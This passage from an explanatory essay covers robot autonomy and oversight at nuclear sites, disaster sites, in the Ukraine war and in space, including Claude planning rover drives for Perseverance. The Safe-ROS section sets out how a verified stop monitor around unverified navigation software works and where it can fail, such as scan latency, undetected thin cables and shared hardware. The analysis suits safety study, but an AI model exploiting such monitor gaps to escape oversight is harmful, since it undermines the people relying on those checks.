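### Nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators require much stronger evidence that a robot is safe than a warehouse owner would, because of what the robot might hit, but they don't usually ban robots from a site. Software that keeps a robot from bumping into things protects the stock in a warehouse, but in a store of radioactive waste it may be what keeps a steel drum from splitting open. That makes it part of the site's safety case, the operator's written argument that the site is safe.

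British regulators classify each function by its importance to nuclear safety. Category A functions play a principal role, such as shutting down a reactor. Category B functions make a significant contribution, and category C covers the rest. The equipment then gets a class from 1 to 3, depending on the category of its function and how heavily the function relies on it. Class 1 equipment needs the strongest evidence. A camera that takes pictures for a later report may have no safety function, even if the same robot carries a collision-avoidance system that does.

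It is hard to produce evidence that a learned component is reliable. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails at most once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. A function that failed exactly once in 10,000 uses would still pass all of those tests about 5% of the time. The tests also have to resemble real use, and distribution shift makes that doubtful. For a short program of written rules, the engineer can add a mathematical proof that covers every case. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the choice between the two approaches as a trade-off, since machine learning usually copes better with large, complicated problems.

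Britain has no blanket ban on learned components, but these demands tend to keep them out of the most important safety functions. Members of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write principles for robots in hazardous places, which, according to Luckcuck and colleagues, call for autonomous parts to be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". Luckcuck and colleagues also suggest letting an inspector query a rover's planning software before the rover starts work. For example, the inspector could ask why the rover can't drive to a point right beside a drum. The planner would test the instruction without moving the rover, and should report that the point is closer to the drum than its rules allow.

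### Safe-ROS: a verified monitor around an unverified controller

Designers can also leave the complicated software unverified and put a small, verified program between it and the motors. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a robot this way to inspect nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used set of tools for connecting a robot's programs. Their robot was a small four-wheeled vehicle with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Ordinary ROS navigation software estimated the robot's position, planned its path and sent speed commands to the wheels. This software relied on estimates and nobody had proved it safe, though it was not a neural network.

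The safety monitor enforces one rule, that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A short program finds the smallest distance in each lidar scan and, if it is below 5 cm, adds the belief "too close" to the monitor. The monitor's only plan for that belief is to send a stop signal. Another program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It normally passes speed commands through unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces each one with zero, and the navigation software cannot override this.

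Benjumea and colleagues verified the two parts separately. For the monitor they used a model checker, a tool that explores every path a program can take, and proved the property

G(too close → F stopped)

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually", so whenever the monitor records that the robot is too close, it will eventually record that the robot has stopped. A simplified model of the program that passes on commands was proved to send only zero speed after a stop request and otherwise leave commands unchanged. The proof does not cover the Python code that ran on the robot.

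The robot then drove around three inspection points, first in a simulated nuclear waste store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In simulation, the navigation software steered the robot too close to obstacles so often that the researchers had to adjust its settings, and the monitor still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within 5 cm.

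The proof covers less than the rule requires. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker couldn't handle exact times. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, about the time many lidars take to complete one scan, so it could hit a drum before the monitor receives the next measurement. Once the monitor has sent the signal, it records the robot as stopped without measuring whether the wheels are still turning. The monitor also doesn't act if the lidar misses a thin cable.

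Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The monitor should have its own computer and sensors, but in the prototype it shared them with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both programs. Stopping isn't always safe, since a robot that halts beside a strong radiation source may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. They consider the method suitable where engineers can state the danger as an explicit rule, which is easier in a waste store with a known layout than in a collapsed building.

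The same design could enforce a boundary on Mars or around a reactor. A monitor that compares the robot's position with a map of forbidden areas needs a correct position and a correct map, but no information about the reasons behind the planned route.

### Disaster sites

The clearest place-based rules at disaster sites apply to aircraft. American aviation authorities can close the airspace over a fire or flood to drones, then give rescue services permission to fly. In January 2025 a drone in closed airspace near the Palisades fire in Los Angeles hit a firefighting plane, tearing a hole in its wing and putting it out of service for several days. A person was flying the drone, but a fully autonomous one would have been equally illegal and dangerous.

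Ground robots have no real equivalent. The officer in charge of the site generally decides who and what may cross the cordon. This works well enough because a tracked robot is unlikely to stray onto the site from a kilometre away. The officer can also close part of a building to robots, for instance where a motor's spark might ignite gas.

Rules on filming victims are patchy. A rescue robot records almost everything it passes, including people who are trapped, half-dressed or dying and can't consent. European data protection law covers footage of identifiable living people but not of the dead. In 2020, after sheriff's deputies shared pictures from the helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant, California made it a crime for emergency workers to photograph dead people at an accident except for official purposes or the public interest. That law wouldn't stop a rescue team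 from recording a robot's search, because the footage serves an official purpose. There appears to be no widely adopted rule on how long rescuers may keep such footage or whether they may give it to developers, who need pictures of real people under rubble to train robots to find them.

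## War: what a robot does when the radio link fails

A human supervisor cannot stop a weapon remotely once its radio link fails, and in Ukraine both armies work hard to break each other's links. Supporters of autonomous weapons often conclude that jamming will push armies towards machines that can complete a mission without human control. Some evidence from the war supports this, but most of it concerns flying drones in the last seconds of an attack. People still steer most ground robots, even though these have worse radio links than drones.

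### How a link fails

A remotely driven robot depends on two signals. One carries commands to the robot and the other carries its camera picture back to the operator. Each receiver has to pick its signal out of the background, and it can do so only while the ratio

S / (N + J)

stays above some minimum. Here S is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is ordinary noise and J is the strength of any jamming. A jammer doesn't have to break the operator's encryption, because it only has to be loud. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 km from a robot reaches it 100 times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away. Engineers can win back some of this difference with better antennas and by changing frequency, and the enemy then adapts its jammers.

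Hills, buildings and wet trees can break a link without any help from an enemy, and so can the curve of the Earth. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres can reach each other across about

d ≈ 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂) km.

An operator with an antenna on a 10-metre mast could reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 km away. A ground robot with its antenna a metre off the ground would lose the link at about 17 km, and usually much sooner because something blocks the signal. A drone has the same problem when it dives towards a target close to the ground.

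Armies also jam satellite navigation. This doesn't cut the link to the operator, but the robot can no longer reliably determine its position, which limits what it can do if the link fails too. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems that lose their link become scrap, falling out of the sky or drifting off course. That is too pessimistic for ground robots, which can stop and stay where they are.

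### Stop, return, carry on or attack

Designers and operators have to choose the robot's response before the link fails. The four basic options each leave people with a different amount of control.

| Response | What people decided beforehand | What nobody can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | That the robot should do nothing more | Move it out of danger |
| Return | That it should go back the way it came | Steer it around a person who has since stepped into its path |
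| Continue a planned route | The destination and the points along the way | Change the destination or cancel the trip |
| Continue an attack | The target, or only a description of one | Call off the attack |

Stopping when the link fails gives the robot the least freedom, but it may leave a load of ammunition in the open for the enemy to find. A drone can hover in place only until its battery runs down. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stand still, so its software must keep controlling its movements even after it stops.

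A robot that turns back when the link fails needs to know its position. If satellite navigation has failed too, it may have to count the turns of its wheels or compare camera pictures, and small errors add up. An error of 2% of the distance travelled puts it 100 metres off after 5 km. Whether it should turn back also depends on its load. A supply robot that loses contact on its way to the front can reasonably do so, but if a robot is carrying a wounded soldier to the rear, retracing its path would take the soldier back towards the fighting.

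Continuing a planned route resembles the E2 level for spacecraft, since people made the decisions in advance and the machine only carries them out. For an unarmed robot, the main danger is that the plan is out of date. The soldiers the robot was supplying may have moved, or a family may be using the road. A vehicle packed with explosives is different, because continuing the route means carrying out the attack.

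In the first three cases an unarmed robot gains some freedom to move and none to use force. If an attack continues without a link, nobody can meet the legal duty to call it off should the target turn out to be civilian. A person has still chosen the target if the machine flies on to the truck its operator marked, but if it loses that truck and looks for another, it becomes an autonomous weapon when nobody can supervise it. Directive 3000.09 forbids American semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from responding to a lost link by selecting targets that no operator had chosen.

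### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, or roughly 225 a day, according to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* reports that most were supply runs. The same robot may have carried out several of these operations, and some may have failed.

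Operators still normally drive supply robots remotely, and they evacuate wounded soldiers in much the same way. CSIS also lists laying and clearing mines among the jobs that uncrewed systems now do in Ukraine. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, so even a robot that a person steers the whole way leaves such weapons behind when it lays mines.

A long trip alone doesn't show that a robot found its own way. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* reports that an amphibious robot carried supplies and ammunition over 40 km of land and water on its first front-line mission. If that took it far from its operator, a direct radio link at ground level probably couldn't have reached it, but a relay or a satellite terminal could have kept the operator in control.

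People also steer and fire most armed ground robots. In *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026), a battalion commander describes how Ukrainian troops filled an old armoured personnel carrier with explosives and drove it into Russian lines by remote control. The vehicle had almost no autonomy. Other robots carry machine guns, which an operator aims through a camera. These guns normally can't fire after the link fails, because nobody can send them the command.

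Russia has also used armed ground robots. In March 2024 its forces sent tracked machines with grenade launchers into an attack near Avdiivka, and Ukrainian drones destroyed several of them. That December a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People operated those machines too. In October 2026, *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* (Lisunova, 2026) described ground robots that strike dugouts and supplies well behind Russian lines and sometimes take prisoners. It is an opinion article urging American readers to take notice, so it is better evidence of what Ukrainian units are attempting than of how often they succeed.

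Ground robots have lagged behind aircraft in autonomy partly because the ground is harder to navigate than the air, where a drone at 100 metres meets few obstacles. A ground robot has to tell a puddle from a flooded crater, and a road that was clear last week may be blocked by a burnt-out truck today. It therefore meets conditions that differ from its training data (distribution shift) almost daily, and a human driver copes with them better than most navigation software does.

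The survival rate of ground robots is hard to estimate because neither army appears to publish a loss rate for its whole force, and individual units have reasons to report their best or worst weeks. The loss rate matters a lot to the economics. If a robot has the same chance p of being lost on every trip, it makes 1/p trips on average, including the one on which it is lost. That is five trips at a one-in-five chance of loss and twenty at one in twenty. An army might accept either figure for a cheap tracked vehicle, but probably not for an expensive one.

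Crews are better documented, at least for flying drones. CSIS puts the team for a single strike by a small piloted drone at three to six people. Each drone has a pilot, while others watch the sensors and the jamming, prepare the explosive and decide whether to attack. A comparable figure for ground robots is hard to find, but a supply run needs a driver, people to load and repair the machine, and often a second pilot whose drone shows the driver the road ahead. These soldiers are safer than if they carried the load themselves, but the army still has to find and train them.

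Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed in July, wants to go much further. In September he announced an "Army of Robots" to bring together investment, production and research, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative in latest move*. The announcement included an AI-generated video of hypothetical robots. Fedorov hopes to see roughly human-shaped robots in combat by the spring of 2027 and an attack with no infantry by that autumn, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. Ukrainian units have already claimed small attacks without infantry, so he presumably means a larger one. His targets are not evidence that the robots can do either.

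### Terminal guidance

Jamming has increased autonomy most in the last stretch of a drone's flight. With terminal guidance, the operator flies the drone by video until the target is in view and then marks it on the screen. The software tracks the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, without needing to identify what it is. If jamming or a low hill then cuts the link, the drone can still finish the attack.

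Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and the units that get new equipment may also have better pilots. But even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want autonomous navigation. A hit here means that the drone struck the object its operator had marked, so the figure doesn't measure how often operators marked the right object.

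Some people argue that terminal guidance doesn't make a drone autonomous, because homing missiles have followed targets by themselves since the 1950s and a person still decides what to attack. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the ICRC's definition treats such a weapon as autonomous.

Critics point to the time that passes after that decision. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 2 km in 72 seconds, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a bus to stop beside the target. At the longer distance, the operator may also have marked only a few blurred pixels, and the software may switch to a similar vehicle on the way. Some systems also draw boxes around likely targets for the operator to choose from, so the software helps select the target as well as steer the drone.

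Calling a drone semi-autonomous seems right if the operator could recognise the target and the drone breaks off if it loses the target. The term is misleading if the operator marks a shape too blurred to identify, or if the software may search for a replacement target.

Jamming has also led armies to adopt drones that stay under remote control. Since 2024 both sides have flown many drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The cable can snag or break, and its length and weight limit the drone. Armies have still bought these drones in large numbers, which is strong evidence that jamming leaves them with options other than autonomy.

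A drone on a cable still needs three to six people for each strike. CSIS calls software "the only way out" of that problem, since one person might then oversee several machines. CSIS also wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, but regardless of that preference, an army that wants to double its strikes with piloted drones needs roughly twice as many crews. The shortage of people may prove a stronger reason for autonomy than jamming, and it would remain even with a link that no enemy could break.

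### Reports of weapons that choose their own targets

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported to the Security Council on fighting in Libya the previous year, and many newspapers took its report to describe the first killing by an autonomous drone. Forces of the UN-recognised government had pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged these troops. It added that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

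The headlines went further than the passage, which describes what the Kargu-2 could do but doesn't say that anyone used it in that mode in a particular attack, or identify anyone it killed by itself. "Remotely engaged" could even suggest that an operator was involved. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, said afterwards that the drone couldn't attack unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had an obvious reason to say so. An autonomous attack may have happened in Libya, but the public evidence doesn't show that one did.

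Russia's V2U drone is a more serious case. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published a description based on drones that had come down in Ukraine, and said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is at war with Russia and gains from making Russian weapons look reckless, but it also had the hardware to examine, which the public discussion of Libya largely lacked. A wreck can show that a drone carried a capable computer and perhaps what software was on it. It usually can't show whether the software or a person picked the target on a given flight, because the damage to the target looks the same either way.

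CSIS writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the machine itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. This is difficult to reconcile with its later statement that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first statement is more careful. The second appears in a passage where CSIS urges the United States to move faster, and CSIS gives no count of such systems or example of an attack.

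The two statements might still both be true if they use different standards. By end-to-end autonomy CSIS means a machine that takes a goal, plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. A weapon can fall well short of that and still be an autonomous weapon system, because the usual definition concerns only the choice and attack of targets. A drone that follows a route its crew planned and then attacks the first vehicle it recognises would qualify. So even if CSIS is right that nobody has fielded complete autonomy, this doesn't mean that nobody has fielded an autonomous weapon. (CSIS would also count the software that assigns targets to drones, which would widen the definition further.)

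Partial autonomy is now common. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. Some V2Us have plausibly chosen targets themselves, but it is much less clear how often they did so or how many of those targets were correct. Russia would be the best source for those numbers but has not published them.

### The Phantom MK-1 trial

The two humanoid robots that the American company Foundation says it sent to Ukraine have attracted more attention than any supply vehicle there, but it is doubtful that they ever worked near the front. DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) reports that Foundation told *Time* it had delivered the Phantom MK-1s in February 2026. In March the company was still describing work near the front as a plan. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc, who spoke of a "moral imperative" to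 send robots to war in place of soldiers, suggested that humanoids could carry supplies and scout places that drones can't enter, such as bunkers.

Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, later gave the American broadcaster CNBC a fuller account. He said the robots had delivered and retrieved cargo in dangerous areas, with support from the US government and the cooperation of Ukrainian officials. Kravchenko, in *CNBC*, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* both summarise that interview, so they are not independent sources. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) cites Militarnyi but reports that the robots took ammunition "to positions under fire", a detail that is not in Militarnyi's article.

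In November, Focal News, a local news site in San Francisco, reported that the trial may not have taken place (*SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*, 2026). Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said that they never crossed the border, and Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc later partly backed down, explaining by email that he had not meant to imply that the company had "actually delivered a demo". The article has no named author, but it names two sources outside the company, whereas the accounts of a successful trial trace back to Foundation. Pathak may have meant some other test, away from the front. The trial is best treated as unconfirmed until someone who saw the robots at work in Ukraine describes it publicly.

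Foundation has exaggerated before. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* reports that General Motors denied claims in Foundation's earlier marketing, and that LeBlanc said he was embarrassed the material existed. Several outlets also credit the company with $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Focal News found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, only four contracts with a subsidiary, worth $3.22 million in total.

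The faults that the company admits are more believable than the successes. The MK-1 can carry only about 20 kg, isn't waterproof and has too little battery life for wide use, Militarnyi reports. It has about 20 motors that all have to work, and it costs about $150,000, or $7,500 per kilogram of payload. Tracked supply robots commonly carry 100 kg or more for far less money. A maker with a new model to sell has some reason to criticise the old one, but other people saw similar problems. A Phantom fell several times during a visit by *Time*'s journalists, according to DefenseMirror, and Focal News describes an MK-1 that failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes during a visit in July.

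It is also unclear how much the robots could have done without a person steering them. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* describes a reporter's visit to the company, where a Phantom was handling children's coloured blocks to collect training data. This is a normal way to train a robot's hands, but finding a path through a shelled trench without a radio link is a very different task.

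Foundation presented its successor, the MK2, in November, although in March it had expected to do so in April. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) says that the robot has a payload of 91 kg and protection against rain and dust, and that the company plans early production for the beginning of 2027. It also lists lessons that the company attributes to its tests in Ukraine, including the need for stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall, all of which engineers could have learned outside a war zone.

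The company's statements about weapons are also inconsistent. *Eric Trump-partnered robotics CEO addresses 'Terminator' fears as he sends combat humanoids* (McGreevy, 2026) reported on November 13 that LeBlanc considered the MK2 ready to fight with machine guns in Ukraine, and that the company was discussing shipments to Israel. Eleven days later InternetUA described the company's defence work as focused on logistics, with armed versions possible if the US military asked for them. Foundation has said that a person would keep the final decision to use force. In March it presented this as compliance with Pentagon rules, but those rules don't require a person to approve every attack. The promise is stricter than the rules, so the company could drop it.

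Foundation's plans now look uncertain for business reasons. RBC-Ukraine reported that the company had talked of making up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. But it failed to pay its staff on October 30, according to *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026). Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on November 25 after a dispute about a company loan to Pathak, and LeBlanc has sued, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Other companies may still build useful military humanoids, though Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind the market's expectations. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expected simpler wheeled machines to have the advantage for now because they cost less.

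One soaked robot is enough to show that a design isn't waterproof, and one successful delivery would show that delivery is possible, but even a well-documented trial of two robots could not have measured how often they fail or succeed. If each robot had the same independent chance p of being lost at the front, both would survive with probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%. So even if both had come back undamaged, the enemy might still destroy such robots three times out of four. To learn whether legs are worth their price, an army would need to send humanoids and tracked robots along the same routes many times, under the same jamming, and count how many of each arrived.

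## Space: how far a robot is trusted when nobody can step in

Nobody jams the radio link to a Mars rover, but the link is too slow for anyone to stop the rover in time. Mars is on average about 225 million km from Earth, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cross that distance. Suppose a driver on Earth sees a hole in the latest picture and immediately orders the rover to stop. The picture is already 12.5 minutes old, and the order needs another 12.5 minutes to arrive. By then the rover has travelled

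d = 2Dv/c,

where D is the distance to Mars, v is the rover's speed and c is the speed of light. Perseverance has a top speed of 4.2 cm a second, as Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) note in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, so it would cover about 63 m. On the Moon the same exchange takes about 2.6 seconds, and the rover would move about 11 cm.

A driver on Earth can therefore steer a slow rover on the Moon, as Soviet crews did with two Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. On Mars, a remote driver would have to move the rover a little, stop and wait for the next picture. A rover driven this way in 10 m steps would spend about 4 minutes driving and 25 minutes waiting for each step, an average of 21 m an hour. Perseverance averages about 93 m an hour when it drives itself. The real difference is larger, because people need time to study each picture and the rover usually gets new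 instructions at most once a day.

No one can watch a Mars rover drive and stop it before it makes a mistake. People can only set limits before the drive and find out afterwards what happened.

### How Perseverance drives itself

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Perseverance rover and plans its daily activities. Its engineers send the rover a destination and a map of areas to avoid, and software called AutoNav finds a path. Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and the software compares the images to calculate the distance to each point. It divides the ground into small squares and stores the average height of each one. It then gives each area a penalty that rises with slope and roughness and is infinite where the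 ground is too steep or people have put it off limits.

The rover can't steer while its wheels are rolling, so it moves in arcs of fixed curvature. In the version that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, the software considered 14 options for turning on the spot (including not turning), each followed by two arcs, with 11 options for each arc. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths, which reach about 6 m ahead. The software ranks them by driving time, a terrain penalty and an estimated penalty for the rest of the trip.

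The rover then runs a clearance check on the paths, starting with the best-ranked. At short intervals along a path, it finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch. It uses these heights to calculate the worst tilt, the worst suspension angles and the smallest gap under the rover's belly, and rejects the path if any breaks a limit. The rover drives only about the first metre of the chosen path before it takes new pictures and plans again.

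The rover's main computers are slow because they must withstand radiation. A single clearance calculation takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and checking every path would take more than three minutes. The rover normally plans its next move while making the current one, and if the plan isn't ready in time, it stops until it is. Earlier NASA rovers that found no safe path stopped and reported a fault, which operators saw the next day, according to *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars*.

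Perseverance may also end a drive early when its position is so uncertain that it could be close to a hazard on its map. The rover estimates its movement by comparing successive pictures, and small errors add up to as much as 35 m on a long drive. In February 2026 JPL began using software that compares a panorama from the rover with a map made from orbit. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that this takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 cm. The software runs on a fast commercial processor with some damaged memory, so the rover runs it more than once and uses a position only if the results agree.

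AutoNav can't recognise soft sand because it analyses only the shape of the ground. People have to mark likely sand traps before the drive, and they sometimes miss one. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand and never got out.

Engineers have loosened the limits gradually. When Perseverance landed, it was not allowed to drive itself on slopes steeper than 16°, a limit based on tests of a similar rover in pure sand. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that for two months in 2024, the terrain was too steep and rocky for the rover to drive itself at all under its existing limits. The team raised several of them after simulations showed that the changes would not harm overall performance, and Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20° by itself. When JPL installed new driving software in August 2025, engineers kept some features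 switched off because they had not finished testing them on the rover's twin on Earth.

People can also override a safeguard if they have a good reason. In late 2024 the rover crossed ground so featureless that its software often couldn't measure its movement, which ended two drives. For the next drive, the team turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They chose that distance because the ground was firm and the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward.

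### How much of the driving is autonomous

AutoNav, Perseverance's autonomous navigation system, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, 2023). By October 11, 2026, the rover had driven 45.22 km, farther than any other vehicle on another world. *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (collectSPACE, 2026) puts AutoNav's share at more than 90%, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity.

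These percentages probably overstate how often Perseverance chooses its own path. Maimone and colleagues also give a figure above 90%, but in their breakdown up to December 2025, the rover steered itself around obstacles for 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23%. The higher figure may include drives in which the software assessed the ground but did not choose the route.

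Even 75% amounts to almost 32 km. Perseverance's longest one-day drive, on June 19, 2025, covered 411.7 m, and the rover chose its own path for 403 m. In spring 2022 it covered nearly 700 m over three Martian days without anyone giving it a path. These drives are strong evidence that the software can avoid rocks and steep ground, but weaker evidence about sand, because people chose the general routes. In 2022, for example, they sent the rover around a field of sand ripples, although the way through was shorter.

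### Choosing rocks to study

Perseverance also chooses some of its own scientific targets with a program called AEGIS, which NASA first used on Opportunity and later on Curiosity. The program looks for the outlines of rocks in a picture, measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, and ranks the rocks by criteria set by scientists. It then points a laser instrument at the highest-ranked one. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS hit the kind of rock scientists wanted 93% of the time on Curiosity, compared with an expected 24% for aiming without it.

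AEGIS is useful because the rover can take a measurement soon after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new site. If it chooses an uninteresting rock, the mission loses a little time and power. Scientists still choose which rocks to drill for samples. A poor choice there is a bigger loss because it uses up a sample tube, and in spring 2025 Perseverance had only eight left.

### The drives that Claude planned

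Rover drivers at JPL normally study pictures of the ground and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. For drives on December 8 and 10, 2025, JPL gave this part of the planning to a language model, Anthropic's Claude, for the first time.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the main inputs were detailed pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and planned a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL also supplied information from its years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from 10 m segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

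Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position along the route and look for hazards. Rover drivers also reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. They divided the route more precisely in one narrow corridor between sand ripples because ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly.

Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures, while JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. JPL may have meant only the data from orbit. The difference matters because the correction, made by people with better pictures, concerned sand, which AutoNav can't recognise and a simulation can miss if its map doesn't show it.

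Perseverance drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. It still used its own cameras to choose a path between waypoints, so Claude was not steering it. The radio delay rules out supervision during a drive, but people checked the plan beforehand, and the rover could wait while they did.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such plans would fail, especially since drivers had corrected the plans. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. But the rover's operations team could clearly use that time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, more than half of the team, left in a little over a year, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them.

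AI planning had not become routine by February 2026, when JPL still described waypoints as normally chosen by people.

### Learned software with a fixed check

JPL has also studied using a learned component on the rover itself. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which parts of a height map the clearance check would reject. They trained it on 9,500 examples from simulated terrain and tested it on 2,500 more, where it was right about 95% of the time.

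An error rate of 5% would be far too high if the network decided where the rover could safely drive. Abcouwer and colleagues used its predictions only to rank the candidate paths. In simplified form, the cost of a path became

C = αG + βP,

where G is the cost of reaching the goal, P is the predicted risk of failing the clearance check, and α and β set how much each counts. The original check still had to approve the path before the rover could take it. If the network wrongly ranked a dangerous path first, the check would reject it and the rover would lose a fraction of a second.

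*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with the rover's existing software in simulation. On difficult terrain, the share of planning cycles that needed too many checks fell from 20% to 7.1%, but the share of successful trips rose only from 69.9% to 72.5%. On terrain data Perseverance collected on Mars, the design needed about a tenth as many checks, although the network had been trained only on artificial terrain. Learning therefore mostly saved computing time, and the rover's safety still depended on the original check. A path through soft sand could still pass that check.

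In 2025, Somrita Banerjee, Abhishek Cauligi and Marco Pavone reported tests of a similar design on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. A neural network proposed a trajectory, and a conventional program corrected it in repeated rounds until it met the limits on movement and distance from obstacles. Starting from the network's proposal cut the number of rounds by 60% for movements that included rotation and by 50% around obstacles like those in the training data. In conditions unlike the training data, the proposals would probably be worse and the reduction smaller, but the conventional program would still enforce the limits.

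In May 2025 the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory ran an experiment without such a check, using a network trained by reinforcement learning (the reward-based training used for legged robots) to control an Astrobee's movements directly. The robot is small and slow and has padded corners, so a mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone. This short demonstration doesn't show that an agency would give a network the same control over a heavy robot arm beside an astronaut.

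### Servicing satellites

Robots that refuel or repair satellites could damage equipment belonging to someone else. Radio delay is less of an obstacle here, since a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite 36,000 km up and return. But spacecraft in lower orbits may have gaps in contact, and two spacecraft drifting a few metres apart can't stop and wait as a rover can.

NASA learned this in April 2005 with a spacecraft called DART, which was supposed to approach an old communications satellite without human help. Engineers had given it no way to receive commands during the mission. Navigation errors made it waste fuel and it bumped into the satellite, while controllers could do nothing about it. (NASA later gave the same name to a spacecraft that hit an asteroid on purpose.)

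Two years later, an American military mission called Orbital Express introduced autonomy more gradually. One spacecraft repeatedly docked with another and transferred fuel and a battery. In early tests it paused at set points for controllers' permission, and in later ones it completed longer sequences by itself. This let controllers find faults before they gave up the power to intervene, but the approach is possible only where people can reach the robot in time.

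### Red teaming a robot for a lunar habitat

Robots that help astronauts inside a lunar habitat would work within reach of people. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), from NASA and the University of Michigan, tried to find the dangers in advance. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a plan or system could fail. The researchers used it to test the robot's model of its surroundings, which listed the possible situations and the actions the robot could take.

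A simple chatbot acted as the red team. It went through the situations that could follow from each action, then challenged the assumptions behind the actions, such as whether their conditions could ever be met. Finally, it asked broader questions about what the model had left out. ChatGPT replied with suggested additions to the model, and one of the researchers narrowed these to two to five changes at each stage. The researchers repeated the process five times for each of eight settings, including a lunar habitat, a household and two scenarios based on films.

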